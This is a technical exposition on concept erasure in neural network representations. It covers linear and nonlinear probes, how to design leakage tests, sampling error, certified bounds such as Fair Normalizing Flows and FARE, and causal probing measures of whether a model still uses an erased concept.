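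Processing a vector cannot increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, as does adding the product of the two coordinates as a feature in the XOR pattern. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. A claim that vectors are protected against linear probes therefore has to account for any processing someone might do before fitting one.

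Xu and colleagues also tested transfer between types of probe, two years before the kernel experiment. On three tabular datasets about income, credit and health, they trained representations against one type of probe and attacked them with others. The types were a distance-weighted vote of the training examples, a two-layer perceptron and a three-layer perceptron. Each type usually recovered the least from representations trained against it. A two-layer perceptron reached an AUC of 0.857 when recovering the sensitive attribute from one representation trained against the weighted vote. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5.

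Limiting the family makes estimation possible. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the usable information in a sample of $N$ people differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities. This bound is loose at the sample sizes common in erasure research. Suppose the probes' probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, so $B$ is 4.6. With 2,400 people and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.51 nats, while the most information a probe could recover about a balanced binary concept is 0.69 nats. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 6 million people.

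### When the reader is known and weak

A company that only fits a linear classifier to the edited vectors may not need protection against multilayer perceptrons. Ravfogel and colleagues examined this argument in their work on log-linear guardedness and found that whether it holds depends on how many classes the classifier can predict.

The argument holds when the classifier has two possible answers. Suppose half of the applicants are women and no linear probe predicts gender with an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ or more. The company's linear classifier, which accepts or rejects applicants, is itself such a probe if we read "accept" as "man". Its accuracy on gender is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ plus half the difference between the share of men and the share of women it accepts, so that difference must be below $2\varepsilon$. (Ravfogel and colleagues state the limit as $4\varepsilon$ because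 they add the differences for both answers.) With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a classifier that accepts 50% of women accepts fewer than 54% of men. This limit requires the two groups to be equally large overall, but they can be very unequal within each profession.

They also tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies after linear erasure with R-LACE. For each of 15 random pairs of professions, they trained one linear classifier to tell the professions apart and another to reveal as much about gender as possible through its two possible outputs. The second classifier revealed some gender information because the erasure was imperfect, but the profession classifier revealed much less.

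The argument fails when a classifier has more than two possible answers. Even if it computes a linear score for each answer, picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. This is why the arbitrary classes in the earlier experiment could reveal gender. Those classes were chosen to reveal gender, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary classifier of many professions would leak as much. It does show that knowing the company uses only linear models isn't enough to rule out a leak.

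The size of the permitted leakage matters too. If no linear rule beats 50% accuracy even slightly on balanced data, then every linear score has the same distribution among women and men. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the whole vectors do too, so they are fully independent of gender. The XOR pattern has equal group means but exceeds the 50% limit, because the rule "woman if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1" is right 75% of the time.

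But near-perfect protection against linear rules guarantees very little protection against nonlinear ones. If the XOR pattern is extended to 300 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and a person is a woman if the product of all the coordinates is 1, the best linear rule is right for only about 52.3% of people, while a probe that multiplies the coordinates is always right. In the experiment with R-LACE, the linear gender classifiers scored up to 2 points above the majority guess. Ravfogel and colleagues reasonably treat this as good protection against linear classifiers, but the same margin is compatible with almost no protection against nonlinear ones.

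### Designing a test that could find the concept

The claim that no probe in a nonlinear family can recover a concept usually rests on a search for one that can. A failed search is informative only if it would probably have found such a probe had one existed. The probes should start from new random weights and train on the vectors after erasure is finished. This mattered in Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets, where a new network with the same design as the training probe recovered far more information about the concept than the training probe did.

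The tester should also choose families and settings that the eraser did not use. For Gaussian kernels, the tester should try values of gamma across several orders of magnitude. Nearest neighbours and decision trees take little extra work to add, and they fail in different ways from perceptrons. For each setting, the tester needs to tune the penalty on large weights, the learning rate and the length of training. Otherwise a score of 50% may only mean that the penalty was too heavy, as it probably was for some of the kernel probes in 2022.

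A planted signal is a better check on a probe than high accuracy before erasure. The tester leaves the edited vectors unchanged and gives them a new label. For example, the tester picks two random directions and labels a vector 1 if it falls on the same side of the median along both, and 0 otherwise. If 20% of these labels are then flipped at random, a perfect probe would score about 80%. A perceptron that scores 50% on the planted label has missed a signal known to be present, so its 50% on gender is very weak evidence that gender was erased.

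Planting one pattern is not enough, since a probe that can find an XOR pattern may still miss others. Planted labels that depend on distance from the centre, or that alternate between many small patches, test whether the probe can find the other kinds of structure that erasers have left behind. Akbari and colleagues' perceptrons missed what a narrow Gaussian kernel found, and a control with small patches might have exposed this weakness.

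A learning curve can show whether the probe lacked data. The tester trains the same probe on data from 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and more people and plots its accuracy on new people. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, an attacker with more data will do better. The independence test on Simai and colleagues' codes similarly detected a dependence only in the larger samples. A flat curve at 50% is more reassuring but not conclusive. With alternating patches, for example, a nearest-neighbour probe can stay near chance until the typical patch contains several training examples, and then improve quickly.

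### Sampling error and selection

Even a perfectly designed probe gives an uncertain score on a finite test set. If its true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For a test set of 2,400 people and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 1.02 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of about 48% to 52%. Avitan and colleagues used 2,400 test items for each text setting and 300 for each image setting, where the interval would be about 5.7 points either way for a balanced attribute. An interval of half a point either way requires about 38,400 people. The standard error accounts only for the choice of test items. A probe trained on different data or from different starting weights could have a different true accuracy.

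A probe that scores only two points above chance can still reveal a lot about some people. If it identifies the gender of 5% of people with 90% accuracy and is right half the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 52%. Elazar and Goldberg found a small group of tweets like this. For a hospital that shares patients' vectors, accuracy on the probe's most confident predictions may matter more than average accuracy.

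Selecting which result to report can bias the leakage estimate in either direction. A tester who reports the best of ten probes on the test set will tend to find leakage even where there is none. With 2,400 people and ten probes that guess independently, the best probe scores about 1.6 points above chance on average. A designer who reports the round of erasure with the least leakage will tend to understate it. If true leakage is 2 points in each of 60 rounds and the measurement errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one round appears to have no leakage. In practice the rounds share test items, so their errors are correlated and the chance is lower.

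The remedy is to make every choice, including the eraser's stopping point and the strongest probe, on a validation set, and then use the test set once. Avitan and colleagues apparently selected rounds by their leakage on the test items. They also counted a setting as "at chance" if the probe scored within half a point of the majority guess, but 2,400 items are normally far too few to detect such a small difference. A probe that always gives the majority answer meets this standard exactly, even if the vectors still contain the concept.

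### Why no finite test can detect every dependence

More data and better probes narrow the range of patterns that could remain, but they can't rule out every pattern. Suppose the edited vectors can take $M$ different values, all equally common. In one case, gender is independent of the value. In another, a separate coin toss for each value sets the gender of everyone with that value, so a probe with the full list of tosses would predict everyone's gender correctly.

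A researcher who samples $n$ people can tell these worlds apart only if at least two of them share a value. If nobody does, the genders in the sample look like independent coin tosses in both worlds. The probability that any two people share a value is at most $n^2/2M$. With 10,000 people and a trillion values, that is 0.005%. Any test that wrongly reports a dependence in 5% of samples from the first world will therefore detect the real dependence in the second at most 5.005% of the time, averaged over the possible coin tosses.

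Real vectors have more than enough room for such patterns. If each of 300 coordinates stored only a sign, there would already be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values. Training doesn't produce coin-toss patterns for no reason, so researchers can reasonably assume that any remaining dependence is less irregular. Akbari and colleagues state that their measure of dependence assumes a smooth structure. But this assumption about the eraser's output is least safe when an optimiser has spent many rounds removing the smooth patterns.

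### Bounds that cover every probe

Another approach is to limit how well any probe could do, without searching for the best one. The relevant quantity is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups in how often their vectors fall into the same region:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = \sup_{S}\,\Big[P\big(r(X)\in S \mid \text{woman}\big) - P\big(r(X)\in S \mid \text{man}\big)\Big].$$

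Every probe amounts to a region $S$ where it guesses "woman". Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women inside $S$ and the share of men outside it, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}$ plus half the difference in the brackets. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1 + d_{\mathrm{TV}}}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0.04, no probe exceeds 52%. The distance also limits unfairness, because the rates at which a yes-or-no classifier using the vectors accepts the two groups can differ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. Small values of kernel measures such as HSIC or the maximum mean discrepancy give no such limit. In the earlier example, the normal and two-point groups had a tiny maximum mean discrepancy with a wide kernel, but their total variation distance is 1.

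$d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is hard to calculate because, by the coin-toss argument, samples alone can't give a useful upper bound on it. Any method has to assume something about the distributions or restrict the form of the edited vectors.

#### Known densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, start from known probability densities for the original vectors of each group. They use two encoders, $f_0$ and $f_1$, one for each group. Both are normalizing flows, neural networks that are invertible by design and make it easy to calculate how much they stretch or compress space at each point. The density of group $a$ after encoding then follows from its density before:

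$$\log p_{Z_a}(z) = \log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right| .$$

Training brings the two encoded densities as close together as possible. This eraser uses a different invertible map for each group, since a single invertible map applied to everyone can't remove a concept. Every encoded vector has one possible original among women and another among men, and if the two are equally likely, nobody can tell which is the real one. The earlier example of subtracting 500 from each man's number works the same way. Using separate maps requires knowing a person's group before encoding their vector.

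When both densities are available, the best possible probe guesses the group whose density is higher at each point. Researchers can measure its accuracy on new samples, with ordinary sampling error, and that accuracy is an upper limit for every other probe.

Balunović and colleagues compared the flows with adversarial training on artificial data where a perfect solution exists. One group forms two clusters around $(-3, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, and the other forms two around $(-3, -3)$ and $(3, -3)$. The task is to predict whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Reversing the signs of the second group's coordinates makes the groups identical and leaves the task easy. Across 100 random starts, adversarial training was unstable and rarely hid the group, while the flows hid it reliably. They also found that several adversarial methods failed against probes from outside the family used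 in training, such as larger networks, whereas the flows' bound doesn't depend on the probe's family.

The guarantee depends on the densities, which Balunović and colleagues had to estimate in practice, so it holds for the estimated distributions but not necessarily for the real ones. In their experiments, the calculated limits held for attackers on real data, which is encouraging, but they tested only particular attackers. The data were also tables of the kind used for loan or insurance decisions, and estimating a density for the 768 coordinates of a BERT vector is far harder.

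#### A finite set of outputs

In *FARE*, an overlapping team (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) criticises this dependence on density estimates, arguing that reliable estimates require restrictive assumptions about the data. Their stricter conditions for a practical certificate are that it holds with high probability for the data owner's actual sample, requires no assumptions about the distribution or the type of probe, and gives a bound below the trivial limit on real datasets. They reject certificates that cover only kernel models, because the owner can't control what type of model the recipient uses.

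FARE meets these conditions by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into $k$ cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. A probe can then use only the number of the cell, and its best strategy is to guess the group that is more common there. If $p_0(i)$ and $p_1(i)$ are the shares of the two groups in cell $i$, the best balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(p_0(i),\, p_1(i)\big).$$

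FARE estimates these shares from a sample and uses confidence intervals to turn them into an upper limit. A simpler bound than FARE's own shows how this works. With $k$ cells there are only $2^k$ possible probes, one for each way of assigning a guess to every cell. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of each probe, and adding up the failure probabilities covers them all. For $n$ women and $n$ men who played no part in building the cells, the true distance exceeds the observed one by at most

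$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table assumes 5,000 people in each group, 95% confidence and an observed distance of 0.02.

| Cells | Most information per person | Limit on any probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 52.6% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 57.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 69.7% |

This doesn't contradict the coin-toss argument, which applies only when there are far more possible values than people in the sample. FARE avoids the problem by allowing few values, but loses detail as a result. Jovanović and colleagues report favourable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on several real datasets, where the recipient wants to predict something specific such as income. A language model could not continue its computation if its representation were reduced to one of 100 cells, so FARE doesn't replace an eraser like LEACE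 or MANCE.

Both kinds of bound apply to the vector alone and to people from the same population as the sample. The certificate doesn't cover what a recipient could infer by combining the vector with a patient's name or postcode.

### Whether the model still uses the concept

Researchers often want to know whether the rest of a model uses a concept encoded in its vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing this by erasing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's vectors, passing the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words, and observing how the predictions change. The paper found that a probe's high accuracy on a property doesn't mean the model uses that property for its predictions.

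The method assumes that the change in behaviour measures how useful the erased information was, but this measure can be wrong in either direction. If the predictions stay the same, the model may not use part of speech, or it may still use a nonlinear encoding of it that survived the edit. If the predictions get worse, the edit may have removed something else that the model needed.

After an edit to the final layer, the model uses a linear map to score every word in the vocabulary, then chooses among those words. Earlier work had argued that linear erasure must prevent this process from recovering a concept because the map is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument fails for the same reason it fails for multiclass classifiers, so the chosen word can still reveal gender.

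When an edit is made at an earlier layer, the later layers that process the edited vectors were trained only on unedited ones. They may be unable to use a signal that a probe trained on the edited vectors finds easily, so successful recovery doesn't prove that the model still uses the concept. Chance-level accuracy also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it. Even if the edited vector is independent of gender, later layers may get gender from the unedited vectors of other words in the text.

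*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) suggests scoring both kinds of error. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity how little it changes other properties. The overall score, reliability, is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}} .$$

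An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and zero completeness. The ordinary average of the two scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare four ways of changing concepts inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It calculates selectivity from a validation probe for a property other than the one being edited. Suppose this probe gives a sentence a 90% probability of being in the past tense before the edit and 80% afterwards. The total variation distance between the two predictions is 0.1, and the largest possible distance from 90% is 0.9, so selectivity is $1 - 0.1/0.9$, or about 0.89.

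The paper reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, but on one set of tests the older method FGSM scored higher on selectivity. FGSM was originally a way to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to the pixels, so its result is a reason for caution about the scores. They are based on what validation probes detect, and those probes can miss a nonlinear trace of the concept too. A completeness score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the model still has access to the concept.

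An edit can greatly change what a model writes while leaving much of the concept's information in its vectors. Simai and colleagues used their autoencoder to convert the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B from toxic to non-toxic while the model was writing. At the standard strength, the average toxicity of its text fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Yet in the probe test described earlier, new probes could often still recover the original toxicity from converted vectors. Some of the drop in toxicity may be a side effect of broader damage to the text, which also became slightly less predictable to the unedited model (perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81) and less similar to the prompt (similarity fell from 0.387 to 0.352).
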